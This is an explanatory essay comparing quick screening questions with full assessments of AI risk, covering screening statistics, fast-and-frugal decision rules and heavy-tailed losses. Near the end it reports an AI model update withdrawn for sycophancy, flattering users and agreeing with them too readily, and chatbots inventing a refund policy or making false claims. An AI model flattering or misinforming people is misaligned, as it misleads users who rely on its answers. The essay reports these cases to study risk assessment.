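# Quick screening questions versus full assessment of AI risk

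## What screening and full assessment are, and how their errors are counted

In AI risk management, screening means using a cheap first test to decide which AI systems get a full assessment. The test may be a short questionnaire, a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, or a set of automated tests. In a full assessment, specialists study what a system can do, what people use it for, which safeguards surround it and what harm could follow. Full assessments take weeks or months and cost a great deal, so an organisation with many AI systems cannot give one to each. Most of the vocabulary for judging a screen comes from medicine, where doctors have long used quick tests to pick out the patients who need a slower or more invasive one.

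An organisation with 1,000 AI systems might be able to examine only a few hundred closely. Real cases can be larger. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled 445 "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Agencies must apply minimum risk-management practices to high-impact uses or stop them. The label depends on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts another 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then cleared, many of them on that criterion. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". If she is right, some of the 110 may have been wrongly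 cleared, but the count doesn't show how many.

### Uses and models

Organisations screen both uses of AI, such as a hiring tool, and models (the trained systems underlying those uses). A model might be a new release from a frontier developer, meaning one whose models are at or near the state of the art.

Whoever deploys an AI system knows the facts that matter about its use: whom it affects, what it decides, and whether a person approves the result. A questionnaire can collect these facts. The Australian Government's *AI screening questions* has seven questions for managers to answer before they commit any money, and a "yes" to any of them means that the use may need stricter controls. The guide gives a system that automatically handles customer complaints and refunds as an example of a use that calls for more control, while a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings generally needs less.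 The questions don't produce a score, and the guide describes them as a first step before a full risk assessment, not a replacement for one.

A new model has no single use yet, so most of those questions can't be answered. Regulators instead rely on things they can measure, mainly training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and says lawmakers should be able to change the metric, as well as the cutoff, when it stops working. Neither kind of screen can replace the other, because a model trained with modest compute can do real damage inside a hiring tool, and a model that drafts menus for one customer may help another write malicious code.

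The full assessments also differ. One of the best-documented assessments of a use is an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software recommends job applicants based on how they play a set of online games. In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University $104,465 for the audit, under a contract that ran from 26 March to 31 July. The auditors had the source code, the documentation and representative data. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes five questions, all about fairness. The main one was whether the software enforced the "four-fifths rule", a US guideline under which the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. The auditors also looked for ways to cheat the company's fairness tests, safeguards against human error, harmful assumptions in the data cleaning, and any use of demographic data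 in training. According to Wilson's *Algorithm Audits*, pymetrics did not know beforehand which tests the team would run. The result was favourable. At $104,465 each, auditing all 1,000 systems in the example would cost about $104 million, and auditing 300 of them about $31 million.

Assessing a frontier model costs more. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of assurance and attach loose cost estimates to them:

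- At the lowest level, outside auditors spend a few weeks to a few months querying several versions of one system, running private tests for dangerous capabilities and interviewing key staff. The estimate is $300,000 to $600,000.
- The next level takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors reproduce a sample of the company's own evaluations, examine the system with its safeguards removed and read internal decision records.
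- The top two levels involve continuous access over years, at several million dollars annually. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

Full assessments vary in how thorough they are. Auditors at the lowest level can find dangerous capabilities that surface under standard tests, but they miss those that surface only with sophisticated elicitation, meaning the effort to bring out the most a model can do. They also take the company's statements largely at face value.

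### Counting the errors

Counting a screen's errors requires knowing which AI systems are dangerous. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that medical researchers compare a screening test with a "gold standard", such as a biopsy, and treat the gold standard's result as the truth. For AI, the full assessment has to serve as the gold standard, but it can also be wrong.

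A screen that agrees perfectly with a full assessment still misses whatever the assessment misses. The audit of pymetrics, for example, checked whether the company tested its hiring models before release in the way it claimed, on data from past players. It did not examine outcomes for real applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that the company's software scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Pooled together, the applications passed the four-fifths rule: the software recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when each position was analysed separately, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

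Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 systems are dangerous. The base rate, which is the share of dangerous cases among all cases before any screening, is then 2%. Suppose too that the screen has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that a screen flags, so this one flags 19 of the 20 dangerous systems and clears the other, which is a false negative. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that a screen clears, so this one clears 686 of the 980 harmless systems and flags the other 294.

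| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 294 | 313 |
| Cleared | 1 | 686 | 687 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The organisation now has 313 systems to examine, roughly what it can manage, and 687 that nobody will look at again. What its managers want to know about the 687 is how many are safe. Sensitivity and specificity do not give the answer, as Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, pointed out, because the person using a test has to reason from its result. The figure they need is the negative predictive value, the share of cleared cases that are truly harmless. Here it is 686/687, or 99.85%. In general, with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and base rate b:

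NPV = Sp(1 − b) / [Sp(1 − b) + (1 − Se)b]

The 99.85% figure is high mostly because the base rate is low, with only 2% of the systems dangerous. An organisation that cleared all 1,000 systems without examining them would be right about 98% of them. If it instead picked 300 at random for examination and cleared the other 700, it would miss 14 dangerous systems on average, and 98% of its clearances would still be correct. A good screen improves on random selection by less than two percentage points, but it misses one dangerous system instead of 14. The number of missed systems is therefore the better figure to report, although it still treats every miss as equally harmful.

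Two medical tests show that a negative predictive value means little by itself. Monaghan and colleagues use data on 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies, 23% of whom had clinically significant cancer. PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland, had a negative predictive value of 96%, compared with 77% for clearing every man without testing. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) examines the O'Brien test for a type of shoulder injury, which has a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 36%. Among patients of whom 6% have the injury, its negative predictive value is 94%, almost exactly the same as for clearing everyone without testing.

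The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − Se)/Sp, is the factor by which a clearance multiplies the odds of danger, and it does not depend on the base rate. Baeyens and colleagues cite a convention under which a ratio below 0.1 is strong evidence of absence and a ratio of 1 means that the test is uninformative. The ratio is about 0.07 for the screen in the example and 0.94 for the O'Brien test.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the cut-off, the value or number of "yes" answers at which a screen flags a case. In the prostate data, a cut-off of 0.05 caught 99.6% of the cancers but cleared only 3% of the healthy men. At 0.08 the figures were 98% and 16%, and at 0.15 they were 72% and 57%. Raising the cut-off leads to more missed cases but fewer false alarms, so the right cut-off depends on how much harm each error does.

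The example screen is useful for ruling out a danger but poor at ruling one in (showing that it is present), since only 19 of its 313 flags, or 6%, are correct. A flag is a reason to investigate further, because a manager who shut down every flagged system would shut down 294 harmless ones. Medical students learn that a negative result on a sensitive test rules a condition out and a positive result on a specific test rules it in. Baeyens and colleagues object that the rule for negative results holds only where the condition is fairly uncommon. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, the negative predictive value is 94% at a base rate of 20% and only 50% at a base rate of 80%. A company that borrows a questionnaire from a low-risk industry therefore cannot assume that its clearances will be as reliable.

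These calculations all assume that the screen's sensitivity is known, but ordinary use of the screen doesn't reveal it. If the organisation assesses only the 313 flagged systems, it finds 19 dangerous ones, never learns of the twentieth, and may well conclude that the screen caught everything. Statisticians call this verification bias. The organisation could check by also assessing some of the 687 cleared systems, but a random sample of 100 would include the missed one only about one time in seven.

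### The rule of three

Evaluators see similarly few failures when they test a single system. If they run it n times without a failure, they have to decide how much that proves.

If the system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p compatible with a clean record at the usual 95% confidence level solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and found that the data still allowed for such an outcome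 in anywhere from 4 operations per 1,000 to 12 per 100, depending on the size of the series.

If an AI system completes a hundred trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be 3%. Bounding the rate at 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, and bounding it at 1 in a million takes 3 million. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of $40,000 for 21,730 test runs of AI agents across nine models and nine benchmarks, or a little under $2 a run, though costs vary enormously between tests. At that average, 3,000 trials would cost about $5,500 and 3 million would cost about $5.5 million.

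The rule applies to screens too. Suppose the organisation checked its questionnaire against 20 systems already known to be dangerous and the questionnaire flagged them all. The exact upper bound on the miss rate would be 14%, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. Dangerous systems are rare, so it is hard to collect enough of them to show that a screen works.

The bound also holds only if testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, it doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends checking any "zero events" result by asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. If the trials do not resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, the bound does not apply to the failure rate in actual use.

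The 3/n bound depends only on the number of tests, so it doesn't estimate how often the system fails. Two equally safe systems, one tested 30 times and the other 3,000 times without a failure, get bounds of 10% and 0.1%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper bounds adopted out of caution can backfire when used in a later decision. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which combines the clean record with other knowledge about the likely failure rate. For a new kind of AI system, that other knowledge may be limited, and evaluators can disagree about it.

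People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about how to use screens. Some hold that a few simple questions are enough, because a handful of cues (single pieces of information, such as whether a system acts without human approval) provides most of the available information. Others hold that severe risks need full assessment, because a short list of cues leaves out the rare failures that do most of the harm. A third group would use a quick screen to decide what gets full assessment, and would focus on making sure the screen clears very few dangerous cases. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether a short rule is less accurate than a long one, whether questionnaire answers and training compute indicate danger well enough to sort systems by them, whether a quick capability test can rule a danger out or only rule it in, and whether full assessments catch the rare and severe failures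 that screens miss.

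## The view that a few simple questions are enough

The main evidence for short screens comes from research on heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore some of the available information. Since the 1990s, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein, the decision researchers Laura Martignon and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos, and their colleagues have compared such rules with statistical methods that use all the information. Their studies covered cities, hospital patients, firms and vehicles at checkpoints, not AI systems. Short rules save time, and these researchers claim that where data are scarce, a short rule also often predicts new cases as well as a long one, and sometimes better. If the same is true of AI risk, an organisation with 1,000 systems may lose little accuracy by asking three questions about each one instead of thirty.

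### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. Their test question was which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule, take-the-best, has four steps:

1. A person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one. A person who has heard of neither guesses.
2. A person who knows both thinks of the most reliable cue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
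3. If one city has the feature and the other does not (or the person can't say), the person picks the city that has it and stops.
4. Otherwise the person tries the next most reliable cue, and guesses if the cues run out.

A feature's reliability, or validity, is how often the city with the feature is the larger one, among pairs in which only one city has it. Having a football team in the top division had a validity of 87%, and only one city had such a team in 30% of all pairs. Being the national capital had a validity of 100%, but only 2% of pairs included the capital. A screening question can have the same weakness if it rarely applies, even if it is always right when it does.

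Take-the-best never adds up evidence. In one of the paper's examples, it picks city A because A wins on the first cue, although a simple count would pick city B, which has three points in its favour to A's two.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would beat take-the-best, and tested it against five, ranging from simple counting to multiple regression. Simulated people with varying amounts of knowledge judged all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest cities. Take-the-best matched or beat every rival on speed and accuracy. Its best score, about 77%, came from simulated people with incomplete knowledge. Someone who recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them will recognise exactly one city in about half of all pairs, and picking that city is right 80% of the time. In the other half they guess, so they score 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%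 = 65%. If they learned the remaining names, they would have to guess every time and would score only 50%.

That last effect depends on fame going with size, and there is no obvious reason for well-known AI products to be more or less dangerous than obscure ones. The competition is also limited evidence about small samples, because the cue validities were calculated from all 83 cities rather than estimated from a handful. And a score of 77% means getting nearly a quarter of pairs wrong, so a rule can match the best available alternative and still not be good enough to rely on.

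### Equal weights

Another way to simplify is to keep all the cues and give each the same weight. Dawes (1979) reviewed studies of such scores in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. The scorer decides whether each cue is a good or a bad sign, puts the cues on a common scale so that a test mark out of 800 doesn't swamp a grade out of 4, and adds them up. For a questionnaire, this amounts to counting the "yes" answers.

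Dawes compared predictions made with equal weights to those made by human judges and by regression, which calculates the weights that best fit past cases. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, and those for regression come from cases that were not used to set the weights.

| Prediction | Judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
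| First-year grades, 90 students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every case, though the admissions committee's figure in the last row covers only 23 of the 111 students. They also predicted better than regression for every group except the psychiatric patients, probably because of the amount of data. There were 78 patients for each of the 11 test scores, but only nine students for each of the ten measures used to predict grades. According to Dawes, regression starts to predict better than equal weights at 15 or 20 cases per cue. By that standard, calculating weights for a ten-question AI screen would require 150 to 200 systems with known outcomes, including enough dangerous ones to learn from.

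Equal weights lose so little because predictions change slowly as weights change. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Reversing the sign of a cue or leaving out a good one does far more damage, so Dawes still wanted experts to choose the cues. He and Bernard Corrigan had earlier written that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then how to add. Dawes described a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did predict survival.

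### The coronary care tree

Hospitals face much the same problem as an organisation with too many AI systems. Hagen (1997) pointed out in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* that more than half of the patients admitted to US hospitals with chest pain turned out not to have acute cardiac ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart. Coronary care beds are scarce and expensive, but a patient with a heart attack may die if a doctor puts them in an ordinary bed.

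The study that Hagen was introducing has become the standard example of a fast-and-frugal tree, a short ordered list of yes-or-no questions in which every question can settle the decision. In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) had set out to test a different tool, the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a formula that turns seven findings into a probability of ischaemia. Trainee doctors (residents) at a 100-bed rural hospital had been sending 90% of suspected heart cases to coronary care. Green and Mehr gave them cards showing the formula to use in alternate weeks for a year.

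The cards made no difference. Residents sent 57% of patients to coronary care in the weeks with cards and 53% in the weeks without. Both figures were far below the earlier 90%, but the rate had fallen before the trial began, after Green described the instrument at a departmental conference. In interviews afterwards, the residents remembered the seven findings but not the probabilities. Green and Mehr concluded that the residents had probably learned what to look at and didn't need the calculation. They could not rule out other explanations, because there was no comparable group of residents who had missed the conference.

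To show that such a thing was possible, they wrote down two simple rules that a resident might have been following. One was a count, which sent a patient to coronary care if more than two of the findings were present. The other was a tree with three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show changes in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat trace? If so, send the patient to coronary care.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, use a regular monitored bed.
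3. If it is, does the patient have any of the other findings? If so, choose coronary care, and otherwise a regular bed.

Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) give the counts for the 89 patients from the trial year in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*.

| Where the tree stops | Decision | Patients | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST changes | Coronary care | 33 | 13 |
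| No ST changes, chest pain not the main complaint | Regular bed | 29 | 0 |
| Chest pain the main complaint, another finding present | Coronary care | 17 | 2 |
| Chest pain the main complaint, no other finding | Regular bed | 10 | 0 |

The tree flags 50 patients and catches all 15 heart attacks, with 35 false alarms among the other 74 patients. In the same year the residents sent 48 patients to coronary care, including 13 of the 15 with heart attacks, so they also had 35 false alarms. The instrument's hits and false alarms depend on the cut-off, so it has no single score to compare with these. Green and Mehr plotted its results at a range of cut-offs and found that both simple rules did as well as the instrument and the residents.

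Later accounts make the result sound stronger. Woike and colleagues write that the tree was more accurate than the physicians or the regression formula, and *The power of simplicity*, a review of heuristics, says the two researchers implemented the tree to replace the instrument. The 1997 paper reports neither. Green and Mehr scored the tree on patients the residents had already placed. Its lead over the residents was two patients, and it missed none of the 15 heart attacks, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18%.

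If counting the findings works as well as asking about them in order and stopping early, then the order and the stopping can't be the reason for the good result. Both rules use the same list of seven findings, which the instrument's developers had picked from 57 candidates by checking which ones predicted ischaemia best. The short rule was quick to use because other people had already done a long study.

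### How ignoring information can help

It may seem odd that a rule could improve by using less information. Statisticians explain it by splitting a rule's expected squared error on new cases into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error caused by a rule being too simple for the real pattern, and more data won't remove it. Variance is the error that arises because a different sample would have produced a different rule. Noise is the error nobody could predict. Adding cues usually reduces bias but increases variance, so when there are few cases to learn from, a rule with more cues can predict worse. A rule overfits when it fits chance features of its sample.

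The three yes-or-no cues in the coronary data make eight possible combinations, and one way to judge a new patient is to look up past patients with the same combination. Only two of the 89 patients had ST changes without either of the other signs, and neither had a heart attack. Someone using this method would therefore send the next such patient to a regular bed based on only two cases. The tree groups these two with the other 31 patients who had ST changes, and 13 of those 33 had heart attacks. The shortage of cases gets worse quickly as cues are added, because ten cues make 1,024 combinations and most samples will have nobody in many of them.

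Cues also overlap. After the first question picked out the patients with ST changes, only two of the 15 heart attacks were left for later questions to find. A regression still has to estimate a weight for every extra cue, and when cues overlap heavily, those estimates vary widely from sample to sample.

A tree loses nothing by stopping early if no combination of later answers could have changed the decision. Woike and colleagues state the condition in terms of weights. A tree gives exactly the same decisions as a weighted score when each cue's weight is larger than the weights of all later cues put together:

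w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ, w₂ > w₃ + … + wₙ, and so on.

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the coronary tree, with a score above 2 meaning coronary care. A patient with ST changes scores at least 4, so the doctor can stop there. Without ST changes, chest pain as the main complaint adds 2 and another finding adds 1, so only a patient with both scores above 2.

If the weights are instead 4, 3 and 2 and any score above 4 is flagged, no single sign is enough to flag a case, but any two are. The second and third signs together (5) now outweigh the first (4). No fast-and-frugal tree can reproduce this rule, because one answer to its first question must decide the case, and no single answer does so here. Counting the signs and flagging any case with two or more does reproduce it. The same would be true of an AI screen if acting without human approval, having access to payments and taking irreversible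 actions were each harmless alone but dangerous in any pair.

"Ask a few questions" covers at least two different rules, a fast-and-frugal tree and a simple count, and each can fail where the other succeeds. Woike and colleagues describe a 2015 simulation in which artificial investors chose between business plans. When all the cues were equally valid, the count beat both logistic regression and a standard decision tree, while the fast-and-frugal tree did very badly. When validity fell steeply from the first cue to the last, the fast-and-frugal tree beat every other method. In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) likewise expect trees to fail where many weak cues predict well only in combination. Choosing between the two rules takes some knowledge of how strong the cues are, which has to come from cases with known outcomes.

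### Contests with regression and machine learning

The researchers who favour short rules have tested them on real data against much stronger opponents than trainee doctors. Phillips and colleagues wrote free software that builds fast-and-frugal trees, and tried it on ten public data sets, including heart disease, credit approval and congressional votes. They used half of each data set to build the rules and the other half to test them, and repeated this 100 times. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a coin toss scores 0.50. Some of the results:

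| Data set | Cases | Cues | Fast-and-frugal tree | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 68 | 280 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 9 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Room occupancy | 17,895 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average of all ten | | | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The fast-and-frugal trees used 1.76 cues per case and matched the average of a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the votes of many large decision trees. Support vector machines, another machine-learning method, crashed on two of the data sets. They averaged 0.86 on the remaining eight, where the fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85.

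This is a strong result for the short rules, and the individual rows fit the account of bias and variance. Ordinary regression did hardly better than chance with 68 cases and 280 cues. The tree fell behind when there were nearly 18,000 cases, scoring 0.96 against 0.99, which means its average error rate was about four times as high.

Software built these trees, rather than a person choosing three sensible questions. It tried many cut-offs for each cue, kept at most the four best cues, built a tree for every arrangement of exits and chose the most accurate. Two older methods that can be done with pencil and paper averaged 0.64 and 0.75. A version of the software that allowed for interactions between cues did no better than the one that ignored them, which supports the view that looking for interactions often isn't worth the risk of overfitting.

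Woike and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 11 medical data sets with between 62 and 768 cases. They tested the trees mainly against the look-up method, which no method can beat on cases it has already seen. On new cases the trees generally did better. Of 99 results (nine ways of building a tree on 11 data sets), 74 were above the look-up method's curve of sensitivity against false alarms, and only six were below it. Naive Bayes, which uses every cue but treats the cues as independent once the outcome is fixed, had the highest percentage correct overall. On this measure several kinds of tree did worse than the look-up method. On two of the data sets every method performed at chance level because the cues carried no information. A questionnaire that asks about the wrong things would fail for the same reason, however its answers were combined.

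The comparisons therefore give qualified support to short rules. Many methods perform about equally well, so a tree's success doesn't prove that ignoring cues is the best policy, and naive Bayes got its results by simplifying in a different way. But matching the other methods may be enough for a practitioner, because the tree is cheaper. Phillips and colleagues calculate that in the heart disease data, a three-question tree costs about $123 per patient in medical tests, compared with about $300 for using every cue. If a tree starts to perform worse, its users can also check it one question at a time to find which answer is no longer informative.

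Doctors seem to value that openness. In *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians*, Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026) argue that clinicians often have good reason to resist standard decision models, which can be opaque, full of calculations and unable to cope with missing information. They recommend rules that use no more than about five pieces of information, present trees for fetal monitoring and for assigning patients to intensive care, and discuss how such rules might help build clinical AI that is accurate and transparent. Recent hospital studies have found results similar to those of the contests. In *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees*, a four-question tree for use before surgery was nearly as accurate as logistic regression, and a three-question tree for use after surgery was more accurate. When researchers later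 rebuilt the trees on routine hospital records, in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, they chose the version with fewer questions wherever several performed about equally. Medicine also has many short rules that other teams have tested on new patients, which is a harder test than splitting one data set in half.

### Company failures and bank regulation

Finance is closer to AI governance than medicine is, because financial regulators also have to judge large, complicated organisations from limited data. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers used financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better. Regression models built for the same task were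 about 78% accurate on new cases.

Supporters of simple rules have taken this argument to bank supervision. Woike and colleagues report that the Bank of England has used fast-and-frugal trees to assess how vulnerable banks are, and they cite *Taking uncertainty seriously*, a 2014 Bank paper whose authors include Gigerenzer and Katsikopoulos. The small-sample argument suits this field well because large banks seldom fail, which leaves few failures from which to estimate the many risk weights in a complex formula. But the same shortage makes a simple rule hard to check. Libby had 30 failures to test against because half of his firms went bankrupt. A supervisor who picks a ratio because it would have identified the banks that failed in one crisis has to wait for another crisis to find out whether it works.

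### Rare and costly errors

Most of these tests score a rule on its average accuracy, whereas a screen for AI risk has to avoid a few very serious mistakes. Dawes quotes two critics, Remus and Jenicke, who raised this objection in 1978 when they complained that correlations ignore the consequences of misclassifying people. He replied that most social choices depend on ranking. A university with a fixed number of places wants the best applicants, so it only needs to rank them well. He added that the critics had not proposed any way of weighing errors under which human judges would do better.

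Part of that reply also applies to AI. An organisation that can afford 300 full assessments for 1,000 systems does need a ranking. But a correlation describes the whole ranking, and it can be high even if the worst system ranks 301st and so misses a full assessment. The critics' missing cost function is also easier to supply for AI than for university admissions, because a needless assessment wastes money, while a missed disaster can kill people.

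The contests don't settle whether a few simple questions are enough, because dangerous cases were never rare in them. The lowest base rate was 10% in Phillips and colleagues' data and about 25% in Woike and colleagues' data. Woike and colleagues also say that they disregarded the consequences of errors, and Phillips and colleagues do not claim that their ranking of methods would hold if sensitivity counted for more than specificity.

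Both groups do, however, offer a way to build a more cautious tree. Phillips and colleagues give the example of airport security, where a false alarm means half an hour of searching a bag and a miss may mean deaths. Their software lets the user choose a weight w for sensitivity and then looks for the tree with the highest weighted accuracy:

weighted accuracy = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × specificity

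Suppose one tree has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and another has 99% and 40%. With equal weights the first scores higher (0.85 against 0.70), but with w at 0.95 the second does (0.96 against 0.90). Among 1,000 AI systems of which 20 are dangerous, the first tree would flag about 214 and miss two of the dangerous ones. The second would probably miss none, but it would flag about 608, twice as many as the organisation can examine.

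False alarms can do serious harm in other settings. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* describes a three-question tree that helps soldiers decide whether a vehicle approaching a checkpoint is hostile, using cues such as the number of occupants and whether the driver obeys instructions to slow down. An error in either direction can kill someone. According to Woike and colleagues, the tree's performance on past incidents suggests that it might reduce civilian casualties. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a field trial would provide.

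The most cautious tree flags a case as soon as any answer is "yes". Woike and colleagues call it a rake and found that it had few misses and many false alarms on every data set. The Australian Government's seven screening questions work this way. The order and weights of the questions do not affect the outcome, so the designer needs no data to set them. Such a screen can miss a dangerous system only if every answer is "no", either because someone answered wrongly or because no question covered the danger.

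## The view that severe risks need full assessment

People who want full assessment for severe risks object that most of the contests between short rules and statistical methods treated every missed case as equally bad. In the example of 1,000 AI systems, the screen catches 19 of the 20 dangerous ones. If the one it misses does 1,000 units of harm and each of the others does one unit, the screen has a sensitivity of 95% but catches only 19 of the 1,019 units of harm, or 1.9%.

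That is the unlucky case, though. If the missed system is equally likely to be any of the 20, the screen catches the worst one 19 times out of 20, and 99.9% of the harm with it. On average, it still catches 95% of the harm. So unequal harms don't by themselves lower a screen's average performance, but they make the outcome depend almost entirely on one system, which matters a great deal if nobody can undo the harm. The average falls below 95% if the screen misses the worst systems more often than the rest, and much of the argument is about whether it does.

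### Heavy-tailed losses

In some fields a few events cause most of the damage. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020, with loss figures for 4,667 of them. The median loss was about $108,000, but the mean was about $16.8 million, because a handful of losses exceeded $1 billion. The largest 0.5%, some 23 incidents, cost about as much as all the others combined. Nuclear accidents are similar. The Fukushima disaster accounts for 60% of the damage in the data on 184 power plant events in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015).

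Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. The simplest model is a power law, in which m is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly larger losses become rare:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Losses above $10 million are a hundred times rarer than losses above $1 million when α is 2, but only ten times rarer when α is 1. In the second case, each tenfold step up in size adds as much to the total as the step before, so the average has no finite value. Real harms have some upper limit, so a true average exists, but it may depend mostly on events that haven't happened yet.

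For this reason, past averages are a poor guide. Suppose that most AI incidents cost $10,000 and one in 1,000 costs $100 million. The true average is about $110,000. A company that has recorded 200 incidents has an 82% chance of having seen only small ones, and would then estimate the average at $10,000. The problem can be much worse with power laws. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) considered a power law with α of about 1.13, where roughly 20% of cases make up 80% of the total. It takes 10^14 observations to estimate the average of this distribution as reliably as 30 observations would for a bell curve.

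A record of correct "dangerous" and "harmless" verdicts also doesn't show how much damage the dangerous systems would do. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, distinguishes predicting whether an event will happen from predicting how large the loss will be. If losses follow a power law with exponent α above 1, those above a threshold K average Kα/(α − 1). If "dangerous" means able to do more than $1 million of damage, the average dangerous system does $3 million of damage when α is 1.5, $7.7 million when it is 1.15 and $21 million when it is 1.05, and a questionnaire could sort every system correctly without showing which α applies.

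It is less clear that losses from AI follow this pattern. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. But the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022 the notable case involved a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot had invented. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. An insurer that tracked only the incident rate would miss any such growth. However, Trout and colleagues call their data noisy, Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and a few lawsuits can't establish the shape of a distribution. The data on cyber losses are firmer evidence,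 although they end in 2020.

Shevchenko and colleagues also found no proportional relationship between the size of a cyber loss and the number of records exposed or people employed. A screening questionnaire would probably ask about both, but the answers would not be much help in picking out the worst cases. Losses did vary with the business sector and the type of attack, so questions about those would be more informative.

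### How a short list can miss the worst case

A screen can't detect a risk that its questions don't cover. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later said that its automated tests had generally looked good and a small user trial had gone well, but none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had remarked that the model "felt" slightly off, which supports open-ended examination because they noticed something the tests didn't measure. OpenAI released the update anyway, so a fuller review would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

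A questionnaire about how a system is used can have the same gap. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that give customers financial advice. They look alike on paper, but only one has strong filters on its output and proper human oversight. A form that covers what a system does, but not how well its safeguards work, gives both the same result.

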